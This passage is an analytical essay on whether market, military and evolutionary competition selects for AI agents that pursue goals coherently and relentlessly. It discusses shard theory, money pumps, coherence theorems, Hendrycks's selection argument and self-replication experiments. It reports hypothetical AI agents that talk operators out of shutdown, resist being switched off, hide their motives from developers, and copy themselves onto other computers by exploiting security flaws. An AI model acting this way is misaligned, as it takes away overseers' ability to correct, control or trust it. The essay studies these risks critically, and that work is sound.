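# Does competition select for AI agents that pursue goals coherently and relentlessly?

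## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from competition is a forecast about the values of advanced AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training may well produce agents with many values, each of which matters only in some situations. But firms will then choose among these agents, armies will deploy them, and some agents will multiply while others lose their funding. After enough of this, the argument goes, most of the surviving agents will be ones that pursue their goals consistently and relentlessly. If so, it is little reassurance that the first capable agents were varied and fairly manageable.

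The dispute involves two pictures of advanced AI. Much of the older writing on AI risk describes what *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a unitary optimizer, an agent with one overriding goal that determines everything else it tries to get. The other picture comes from people who study how neural networks learn. An episode of the interview podcast AXRP (2023) opens with the question of whether superhuman AI will pursue its goals with ruthless coherence or be closer to "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". Proponents of the argument from competition expect AI to resemble the mishmash at first and the unitary optimizer later.

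### Contextual values and the coherent maximizer

A hypothetical coding agent trained by reinforcement learning cares about passing tests, honesty and its user, but which of these guides it depends on the situation. (Reinforcement learning scores attempts and makes whatever produced the good ones more likely.) While editing code, the agent acts almost entirely to make the failing tests pass. When it writes up its work, it puts accuracy first and reports the test it couldn't fix. When the user mentions being exhausted at two in the morning, it suggests leaving the risky database change for tomorrow, though that doesn't help the tests pass. It has no fixed ranking of the three. When two of them apply at once, as when a test will pass only through a trick the user would hate, the details of the situation determine which one it acts on.

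Contextual values are motivations that are active in some situations and not in others. Shard theory, set out by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, predicts that reinforcement learning will produce them and calls each one a shard. The theory was first applied to humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The brain's reward system responds by strengthening the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. The resulting shard influences the person's decisions around friends but doesn't rank every possible state of the world. The Alignment Forum's entry on *shard theory* applies the idea to artificial networks, where certain inputs trigger a computation that steers behavior, and reward makes similar inputs more likely to trigger it again. On this account, reward shapes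 the agent without becoming what the agent wants. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of GPT-4, which was trained to minimize its errors in predicting text but, in his view, doesn't have minimizing them as its goal.

Now give the coding agent a single measure, the number of tests passed, and have it apply that measure in every setting. It is honest when honesty gets more tests passed and lies when lying does. It lets the user sleep because tired users break things. No number of passed tests is enough for it. This is a coherent maximizer, and the usual formal description is that it maximizes expected utility. It gives every possible outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, estimates the probability *p(o | a)* of each outcome after each available action *a*, and takes the action for which the following sum is largest:

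EU(*a*) = Σ *p(o | a)* × *u(o)*

Suppose a working patch is worth 10 and a broken one −20. Shipping now gives a 70% chance of a working patch, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Another hour of checking raises the chance to 95%, but the delay cuts the value of a working patch to 8. The expected utility of checking is therefore 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.6, so the agent checks before shipping.

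The formula is less restrictive than it looks, because *u* can be any function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses an objection from Rohin Shah and others that a creature twitching on the ground also maximizes expected utility, provided its utility function assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. So knowing only that an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't let us predict anything about its behavior. Grace replies that what matters is the creature's actual internal preferences. Two parked cars may look the same from outside when one holds a contented couple and the other a couple deadlocked over whether to go to the mountains or the sea, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers settle the quarrel. I think the reply works only if the agent has something inside it that can properly be called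 a preference, and Grace concedes that the case for pressure toward coherence is much less clear when it doesn't.

### The premises

Stated step by step, the argument runs:

1. Training yields agents with contextual values.
2. AI agents form populations whose types vary, carry over to successors and succeed unequally.
3. Coherent, relentless pursuit of goals raises an agent's success.
4. This selection is stronger, and lasts longer, than the forces against it.

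So coherent maximizers come to dominate.

We can grant premise 1 for the sake of argument. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) gives it some support by showing that the values language models express shift with the wording of the prompt. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single broad disposition that different prompts bring out differently would produce such shifts, just as separate motivations would. But whether premise 1 is true matters little here, since anyone who rejects it because training already produces coherent maximizers doesn't need to appeal to competition to explain them.

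Premise 2 contains the conditions for selection, in which a population changes because some heritable types get more copies, more funding or longer use than others. The unit that grows or shrinks can be larger than a single running program. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses lineages, which are groups of agents that follow the same policy, such as all the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of one agent configuration. A lineage shrinks when customers leave, whatever happens to any one instance.

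Most of the dispute is over premise 3. The blog post *Agency and Coherence* gives a mechanism for this premise. In its example, replicators have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Others reach a good situation by a wasteful route. A few never double back, so they reach good situations more often and leave more copies. Once these are common, they can also seek out the ones that cycle and exploit them, for instance through money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it certain to be worse off.

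A comment under the post points out that avoiding mistakes can take extra time. Suppose a flawless agent needs 1 unit of time per step, while a sloppier one needs 0.99 units and makes a mistake on 1% of steps. The sloppy agent completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 50.5% at 68 steps and just under half at 69. It therefore finishes first more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, so premise 3 could hold for long tasks and fail for short ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the premise more strongly, arguing that obsession with a single goal confines an agent to a very small niche. That objection doesn't apply to the replicators, which win by not undoing their own work and might have any number of goals.

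Premise 4 is a comparison, so showing that some pressure toward coherence exists is not enough to support it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) infers from the standard theorems only that there is some pressure, possibly very little, because an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, but adds that engineers have often got machines to do quickly what took evolution ages. Coherence also takes resources to maintain, which works against it, and perhaps some buyers want an agent that stops when told. If one government or firm wins outright, the competition may end before it has selected among the agents.

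The argument comes in several versions. In the evolutionary version, which Dan Hendrycks has argued at length, AI agents undergo natural selection much as organisms do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) extends the theory to AIs that design their own successors. In the military version, which Hendrycks also puts forward, armed forces that restrain their agents lose ground to those that don't. In the market version, buyers and investors keep the agents that earn most. In the copying version, the agents that duplicate themselves fastest fill the available computers. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge draws on an essay by Scott Alexander to explain the worry behind the market and copying versions, which is that AIs that replicate very quickly could end up in Malthusian competition, with their numbers growing until resources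 run short. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the copying version formally. In its model, selection can favor agents that serve humans if humans direct enough of their rewards to those agents.

### Four properties that come apart

People who say that competition favors "coherent" agents may have any of several properties in mind.

An agent is consistent if its preferences do not lead it, through a series of its own choices, to an outcome it considers worse than another it could have had. Grace describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If it buys a red ball for fifteen on Tuesday and sells it for ten on Wednesday, it loses five blue balls but has had a red ball for Tuesday, just as a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and back has had time in Paris. The creature is consistent even though its weighting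 changes with the day, and it may be content with one ball.

An agent has unity if one goal, or one fixed weighting of goals, guides it in every situation. The Tuesday buyer lacks unity. The buyer can be described as having it if "Tuesday red balls" count as a separate good with a fixed price, but any agent can be described as having unity this way, including the twitching creature. Unity is therefore informative only when the description of the goals leaves out the situation. An agent can also have unity and lack consistency. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win might rate position A above B, B above C and C above A, and so move a rook around the same three squares until the game is a draw.

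Relentlessness means pursuing a goal without satiation, limits on scope or side constraints. Consider a business agent that cuts prices without limit to raise volume when selling, and haggles without limit to protect the profit margin when buying. It is relentless in both settings but weighs volume against margin differently in each, so the firm ends up with less of both than a steady policy would have earned.

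An agent with growth-oriented values wants expansion, resources or survival for their own sake. These values are the main concern in Nick Bostrom's and Joe Carlsmith's versions of the argument. An agent might value having more copies of itself but plan badly for it, work on it only when it has little else to do, and stop when its operator objects. The reverse case, a coherent agent without growth-oriented values, matters more. A coherent maximizer that cares only about proving theorems will still want computers, because resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. This is called instrumental convergence. For a long time, the theorem-prover may behave just like an agent that values growth, but it will eventually use up its computers if doing so lets it prove one more theorem.

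Evidence that competition favors one of these properties is therefore not evidence that it favors the others. If agents with circular preferences go broke, that supports selection for consistency, but such selection would not eliminate the Tuesday buyer. If customers pay more for a coding agent that works through the night, that supports persistence within a task, though the same customers may want it to stop in the morning. Grace hypothesizes that coherent agents push harder toward their goals because coherent strategies waste less, which would partly link the properties. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat won't get far in either direction. That is a fair reason to expect some unity along with consistency, but not to expect relentlessness, since a single driver can still stop after reaching the destination.

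### Selection, training and reflection

Grace lists three ways an agent might become coherent: the agent reforms its own preferences, the process that creates the agent makes it more coherent, or coherent agents have an advantage over incoherent ones. The argument from competition rests on the third. Grace works out the first and expects the other two to be similar, but admits to not having thought them through.

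During training, an algorithm calculates which small changes to a network's internal numbers would have improved its score, then makes those changes, which are called gradient updates. This process alters a single network and doesn't require rivals. *Agency and Coherence* describes most such training as solipsistic and predicts that it will push less strongly toward coherence than a world full of scheming competitors would, although even gentle pressure adds up over enough training.

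Selection can make one type of agent more common without changing any individual agent. Suppose firms run 500 steady agents and 500 erratic ones, all with fixed values, and each year renew 90% of the steady agents and 80% of the erratic ones. After ten years, about 174 steady agents and 54 erratic ones remain, so the steady share has risen from 50% to 76%.

An agent might also become more coherent by reflecting on its own goals. In a published exchange of comments, a critic asked a proponent of shard theory whether a shard-based agent "likely eventually turns into something like an EU maximizer" (EU stands for expected utility). The proponent conceded much of this, using the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds, and whose dog-shard makes it daydream about dogs while it works. The agent ends up with fewer diamonds and, over its life, less time with dogs. Both shards would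 gain from an arrangement that stopped the daydreaming, so an agent with enough time and the ability to modify itself will want one. The proponent expected many kinds of shard-based mind to settle down as "EU optimizers", but thought this a mild claim, because the shards themselves would choose the utility function. They would reject any function that they could foresee filling the universe with worthless imitations of dogs and diamonds. Reflection of this kind leads to consistency and probably to a good deal of unity, but it leads to relentlessness only if the shards want that.

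The critic still objected that the shards might make a mistake in choosing a utility function, or choose one that suited the AI but was terrible for people. The critic also worried that competitive pressure might force such agents "to become more optimizer-like before they're ready". This last worry is the argument from competition, and an agent's good judgment doesn't protect it from that pressure. An agent could see exactly what it would lose by becoming a maximizer, refuse, and then be replaced by a rival that did become one.

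## Whether AI agents undergo natural selection, and how fast

An agent that refuses to become a maximizer can lose its place to a rival only if selection acts on the population they both belong to. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal success (premise 2), the conditions listed by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Because the conditions don't include genes, Hendrycks (2023) could apply them to software in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In AI, the evolving individuals might include fine-tunes, which are copies of a model trained further for a narrower use, and scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and memory.

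| What spreads | How versions differ | How later versions resemble earlier ones | What makes a version spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Training data, architecture, character | Developers reuse data, code and methods | Revenue, computing power |
| Fine-tune | Further training | It starts from its parent's weights | Adoption by users |
| Prompt or scaffold | Instructions, tools, memory | People copy and edit it | Results, imitation |
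| Deployed instance | Task, memory, permissions | New copies load the same files | Renewals, workload |

Inheritance among AI systems can be loose. Hendrycks argues that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because its developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Products can also inherit from their rivals. Microsoft, for example, replaced its Internet Explorer browser with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Selection at different levels can also conflict. An instance that talks its operator out of shutting it down keeps running, but if customers dislike this and leave, the whole model family shrinks.

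So AI meets the conditions for natural selection, but we can infer little from this about which traits will spread. Hendrycks's own examples of things that meet the conditions include car designs, legal systems and musical genres.

### From competition to selfish behavior

Hendrycks also claims that selection will favor selfish AIs. "Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it.

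The argument starts with firms and governments adopting AI agents because they cost less and work faster than people. Each user gives its agents different goals and constraints. For example, one firm tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus illegal ones, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed. Rivals then copy what works. Overseers who go months without needing to correct anything stop checking and begin to hand over open-ended tasks and access to bank accounts. Agents that are hard to switch off stay in use longer. Eventually the agents design their own successors, the generations get shorter, and the original developers' intentions matter less and less.

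Hendrycks doesn't expect the usual evolutionary causes of kindness to protect people. Reciprocity works only while humans have something to offer in return. Kin selection, which favors helping relatives, would make AIs help one another, since they have far more in common with each other than with us. Hendrycks cites the move from programs like the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks, whose workings they mostly can't, as evidence that competition already erodes safety. But developers made that move because neural networks could do things the older programs couldn't. It shows that people will give up transparency for ability, but it doesn't show that they prefer agents without scruples.

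The step about breaking the law is the most relevant to relentlessness, because a relentless agent has no side constraints. Extra options help an agent only if it judges well when to use them and others don't treat it worse for being willing to use them.

Hendrycks also does not predict a coherent maximizer. In an appendix, he argues that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would not be very fit among rivals that lacked the obsession. Hoarding power can also lower fitness, because an agent may do better by giving resources to offspring that differ from it and so don't share all its weaknesses. A selfish AI of this sort could have many separate drives, as a lion does. The argument directly supports selection for growth-oriented behavior and gives some support to selection for weaker constraints, but hardly any to selection for unified goals.

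In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion without a model, although biology and economics offer many suitable ones. Cowen wanted a model to include the fact that people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use contracts that reward agents for good work, and to stop investing in agents that shirk. The complaint is fair, because the direction of selection depends on who selects and what they want. But both mechanisms require people to tell good work from bad. Hendrycks expects some agents to succeed by merely appearing useful, and those agents would also please their users and be rewarded.

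### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, generalize Cowen's point about pleasing people. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have favored obedience and low aggression in many breeds, and people often kill dogs that attack humans. This selection is harsh, but it produced the opposite of selfishness because humans controlled which dogs reproduced. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets to reproduce.

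They add, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, small random changes pass from parents to offspring. GPT-5 didn't come about through GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. AI engineers make large deliberate changes, borrow from competitors' products, and have some idea what the results will be.

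Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. Hendrycks had already argued that people mostly select what keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development amounts to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer during decades of competition. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers and face lawsuits. The Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy.

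These examples show that competition can reward safety when outsiders can see the failures and penalize the firm for them. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an agent that quietly bends the rules for its owner may harm only third parties, so the owner has little reason to complain. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI can go wrong in more ways than a reactor can, and that its makers understand it less well, but they reply that breeders bred crops successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA, though the crops occasionally turned out poisonous.

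Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that technologies survive by being useful to people, and that reinforcement learning from users' feedback speeds up this process. Heylighen expects the result to be AI that is submissive or sycophantic, "the opposite of selfish, dominant, or competitive". Heylighen also considers sycophancy dangerous, and blames it for cases in which chatbots encouraged users further into paranoia and psychosis.

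That danger also weakens the argument. An agent that tells users what they want to hear has become good at getting people to keep it, which can differ from serving them. A useful agent can also be relentless, since a user who wants a debt collected may prefer an agent that never gives up. Heylighen gives a good reason not to expect a drive for dominance by default, but what an agent does to please its user depends on what that user wants.

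A clever agent might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich object that an agent with a motive to hide must already be selfish, so this can't explain where selfishness comes from. For selection to build up selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers noticing and responding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, think breeding can go wrong without this build-up, because breeders have to judge complex AI by its behavior, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. But if no test can detect a flaw, breeding will neither spread nor remove it, unless the flaw gives the agent an advantage once it is in use.

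### How fast selection works, and how retraining can cancel it

If relentless agents leave 5% more copies per cycle than other agents, the ratio of relentless agents to the rest grows by a factor of 1.05 each cycle. For relentless agents to go from 1% of the population to 99%, this ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.05, or about 188 cycles. The first 49 or so bring them from 1% to 10%.

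How long 188 cycles take depends on the length of each cycle. If a company revises its agents' prompts every day, they take about six months. If it replaces its models every six months, they take 94 years, although a 50% advantage would reduce this to about 11 years. Hendrycks expects AI generations eventually to last minutes or less. Copying a program may well be that quick, but selection also takes time because differences in success have to show. Faster copying won't shorten the month a customer might need to find out which of two agents does better work.

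Meanwhile, developers keep changing the agents. The Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population, separates this effect from selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of successors it leaves, Δ*z* is the average difference in trait value between it and those successors, and a bar marks a population average. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes in the trait between individuals and their successors.

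Let *z* be 1 for relentless agents and 0 for others. Suppose half the population is relentless, and relentless agents leave 1.1 successors each while the others leave 1. Average success w̄ is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025, so selection raises the relentless share by 0.025 / 1.05, or 2.4 percentage points, from 50% to 52.4%. If retraining also removes the trait from 5% of the relentless agents' successors, the second term is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05) / 1.05, or −2.6 points, and the share ends the cycle at 49.8%.

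If the advantage and the conversion rate both stay the same, the relentless share settles at 45% rather than falling to zero. Eliminating the type would take a conversion rate above 9.1% per cycle, because only then would each relentless agent leave, on average, fewer than one relentless successor when the type is rare. With an advantage of 5% instead of 10%, a conversion rate of 5% would be enough.

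Hendrycks cites the Price equation to justify applying Darwinian ideas to AI. But the more exact conditions in the paper's appendix require that variation carry over "without developmental bias", which amounts to setting the equation's second term to zero. That term is important when developers retrain every release. Hendrycks argues more convincingly that an agent may learn to conceal a trait instead of losing it. If half of the apparent conversions in the example were concealment, the true conversion rate would be 2.5% and the relentless share would rise to 51.1%. Developers may also add relentlessness because they think it sells. If they give it to 5% of the other agents' successors, the relentless share reaches 54.8% in one cycle.

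### Copies without supervision

Boudry and Friederich concede that if AIs began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, the AIs could go feral, as domestic animals do when people stop controlling their breeding. They would expect many generations of truly Darwinian competition to produce AIs that seek dominance and resist being switched off, and they agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous.

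Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral. Boudry argues that methods that improve prompts and models by repeated selection are a form of domestication because humans define the benchmarks.

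How close the feral case is remains in dispute. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security flaws. They say this behavior is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators have no way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

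Replication alone doesn't produce evolution, because selection requires copies that differ. An agent that copies its weight file, which holds the numbers that make up its neural network, gets an exact duplicate. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore tried other ways for a language model to reproduce. In the main design, each model carries a genome, a short program in the form of text. When the genome runs, it trains a new model from scratch to recite that same genome. A fixed software environment then prompts the new model with "Let there be life!", and the model's output becomes the next genome, with any mistakes in the recital acting as mutations.

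The simplest ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes and a network of about 1.2 million parameters. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal, since almost any change breaks a program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but doesn't run. Mutations in the comments were harmless, and the offspring inherited them.

To see whether selection could improve such models, Hintze started a population of 100 from an ancestor that copied itself exactly only 5.5% of the time. Each model could use the same amount of computation, so one that needed less for training could produce more offspring. After 16 generations, the rate of exact copying had reached 92%, mainly because of two mutations that changed the network's width and learning rate. In an earlier experiment, the models that replicated fastest became the parents whether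 or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent slots, but its offspring couldn't replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

Another lineage evolved a controller for a simple game in which an agent catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. The lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps, helped by a part of its code that directed mutations to the controller. Traits that Hintze didn't select for decayed. One lineage began with the answers to 100 factual questions and could answer 84 of them after 300 steps.

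Hintze also let models copy their weights and mutate the copies directly. None of the 400 populations evolved a nearly perfect controller. At the highest mutation rate most of them died out, but 12 populations survived because changes in their weights had disabled the line of code that made the mutations. Models that had stopped mutating took over because none of their offspring carried fatal errors. A language model can thus lower its mutation rate to zero, which no organism can do, and so stop evolving.

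Hintze had a pre-trained language model with 0.6 billion parameters teach a child model by generating its training text. The child learned to copy the genome well. But after 2 billion tokens (pieces of words), which take about two days on a rented high-end chip, its margin over chance on standard benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. Producing 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on a consumer graphics card.

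This is fairly strong evidence that large models won't soon evolve on their own by these routes, though Hintze didn't test a model that copies its weights and then fine-tunes the copy on data it inherits and varies. The experiments are less relevant to competition in markets, where developers supply the variation. Exact copying helps selection there, because every copy of a successful type keeps the trait that made it succeed. An escaped model that copied itself exactly would also keep its contextual values, and only a different type could outcompete it.

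### Learning and directed search

Boudry and Friederich doubt that even feral AIs would evolve blindly for long, because intelligent systems could plan their own development. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stressed, when it announced the paper on evolvable AI, that such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare the speed of these processes mathematically. (Their companion model of the coevolution of humans and AI supplies some of what Cowen asked for.) In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in a given period. A lineage grows fastest if it takes each action as often as that action succeeds. When the odds change, some of the population already behaves in the way that is now best, while the rest behaves in the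 old way. Lo and Zhao ask how quickly the population recovers the growth it loses through the old behavior.

Under Darwinian evolution, behavior stays fixed and the better-adapted lineage gradually replaces the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also learns, closing a fraction λ of the gap in its behavior each generation and passing the improvement on. Under agent-directed evolution, it first generates several variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and learning then improves that one. In the long run the lost growth shrinks exponentially, at these rates per generation:

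- Darwinian: 2Δ, where Δ is the adapted lineage's initial advantage in growth rate
- Lamarckian: −2 ln(1 − λ)
- Agent-directed: −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2*G*, where *G* is the expected gain from the best variant

Suppose that one action's chance of success changes from 50% to 70%, which makes Δ about 0.082. Suppose also that learning closes 20% of the gap per generation, and that an agent tries four variants, each of which closes a random share of the gap up to half. The lost growth then shrinks by about 15% per generation under Darwinian evolution, 36% under Lamarckian evolution and 77% under agent-directed evolution. Darwinian evolution also takes longer when the adapted lineage starts out rare. Starting at one in a million instead of one in a hundred adds roughly 112 generations. Under the other two processes, a population can adapt even if no agent has the right behavior at the start.

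This ranking holds only when learning is effective enough, and the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction. More important for the argument from competition, the model shows that learning makes the lineages alike, so selection has less and less variation to act on. Where a lineage ends up then depends on what its evaluator measures. Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only gets the lineage to the wrong behavior sooner. Natural selection acts on real outcomes, so it can eventually correct the population's behavior, but perhaps slowly.

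An evaluator that rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences could therefore produce relentless agents within a few generations, even without rivals. Rewarding agents for stopping when told could remove the trait just as fast. For agents that improve themselves this way, competition would matter mostly by influencing what the evaluators reward.

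## Whether competitors can exploit inconsistent preferences

Competition could make agents more consistent even if no evaluator rewards consistency, because rivals can sometimes take money from an agent whose preferences conflict. An agent that keeps losing money to these "money pumps" goes broke, or its owner replaces it. According to the selection form of the coherence argument, the agents that remain after enough rounds of this will act as if they maximize expected utility. *Crystal Healing*, a 2023 blog post, separates coherence theorems, which describe ideal agents, from selection theorems, which would describe the agents that particular kinds of training produce. It adds that much of the content of coherence theorems lies in the money-pump arguments for their conditions.

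### A money pump with prices

Suppose a purchasing agent compares three cloud-computing contracts on price, speed and reliability.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Reliability | C | A | B |

The agent prefers whichever of two contracts wins on at least two criteria. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each criterion alone gives a consistent ranking. It will pay up to $50 to switch to a contract it prefers.

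The agent holds contract A. A reseller offers to replace it with C for $40, and the agent accepts. The agent then pays another $40 to replace C with B, and another $40 to replace B with A. It now has the contract it started with and $120 less. At $40 each, 250 swaps use up a budget of $10,000.

The pump works only if a reseller knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and can supply all three contracts. Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that an agent gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that nobody attempts. But AI agents may be easier to exploit than people, because thousands of copies can share the same preferences, and a rival who rents access to the model can test it in private until they find a cycle in its preferences.

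Would-be exploiters also compete with each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences don't fit expected utility theory. In the example, if arranging a swap costs a reseller $2, rival resellers should push the price down from $40 to about $2, so emptying the budget would take about 5,000 swaps.

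The agent may also avoid exploitation by planning ahead. Suppose it knows about all three offers, and that refusing one ends the series. If it held B at the last offer, it would pay for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean giving up C and paying another $80 to end up with A, which it likes less than C. So it will refuse the second offer, which makes the first safe to accept. It pays $40 and keeps C, and the reseller makes only one ordinary sale. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps describes more elaborate ones, meant to work even on agents that know every offer in advance.

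An agent without foresight can still keep a record of what it has given up. If it refuses to pay to get any of those things back, the pump stops after two swaps, when the agent has paid $80. This defense is imperfect because the agent is left with B, which it likes less than the A it started with. Its owner could also cap the number of paid switches. Neither remedy requires the agent to have consistent preferences.

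### Where Bales finds that the argument fails

The usual route from money pumps to expected utility goes through a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** between any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
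- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

Bales reconstructs the argument with two main premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of these conditions will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that advanced AI will avoid such losses. A third premise, which makes the conclusion useful, is that we can predict an AI's actions better if we know that it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales rejects all three.

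The first premise fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that works against an agent that violates it. Suppose a hospital's agent won't accept any risk of leaking patient records, however small, in exchange for better service. It will pay $1 to remove a risk of a leak, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. That may be foolish, but each payment makes a leak less likely, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss.

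This gap in the argument matters to whether competition selects for relentless agents, because an absolute refusal to risk some outcome works much like a side constraint. Competition could still eliminate an agent that spent its whole budget on reducing ever smaller risks. A narrower rule about the agent's own conduct, such as never sending records to outsiders, would use far less of the budget, and a money pump gives the agent no reason to drop the rule.

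Bales challenges the second premise by observing that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycle as the purchasing agent's three criteria. Boards still vote this way despite intense commercial competition, presumably because the cycles seldom do them much harm or because voting has other benefits. Protection against money pumps also does little to prevent more common kinds of exploitation, such as fraudsters using false information or skilled investors profiting from knowing more than the people they trade with. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to teach an agent about finance than to remove the last cycles from its preferences.

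Bales describes a further problem that arises when an AI designs its successor. The purchasing agent prefers C to A. It could remove the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C, but that successor would pay to exchange C for A, which the original agent would regard as paying to be worse off. An agent with circular preferences therefore has some reason to keep them, even when it could repair them.

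### Agents that can't rank everything

Completeness is a second weak point. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none supported the usual conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention exploitation. The Dutch book arguments, which show how a bettor can be certain to lose, restrict an agent's beliefs about probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does deal with strategies that are worse than an alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely and proves it false in general.

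An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would take the egg if it came with a dollar. But many people who have no preference between the two would still have no preference after the dollar was added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps doesn't maximize expected utility.

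A rival might try to exploit a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose a research agent holds $1,000 of computing credit and has no preference between that and access to a private archive. It also has no preference between the archive and $990 of credit. It may swap the $1,000 for the archive and later swap the archive for the $990, which leaves it with a certain loss of $10.

The agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps, so Thornley proposes a rule that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up $1,000 of credit, the agent refuses the $990 and keeps the archive. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the $990 to the archive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a similar rule that the philosopher Petersen formalized in 2023.

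Thornley proves that the rule never conflicts with the agent's preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from them. In markets, agents often don't know what trades they will face. Suppose the archive closes unexpectedly and its owner offers $600 of credit as compensation. The rule forbids the agent from accepting, because $600 is worse than the $1,000 it gave up, and from refusing, because getting nothing is also worse than the $1,000. An agent in an uncertain market would need a looser version of the rule, which might not protect it completely.

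### Committees that bargain

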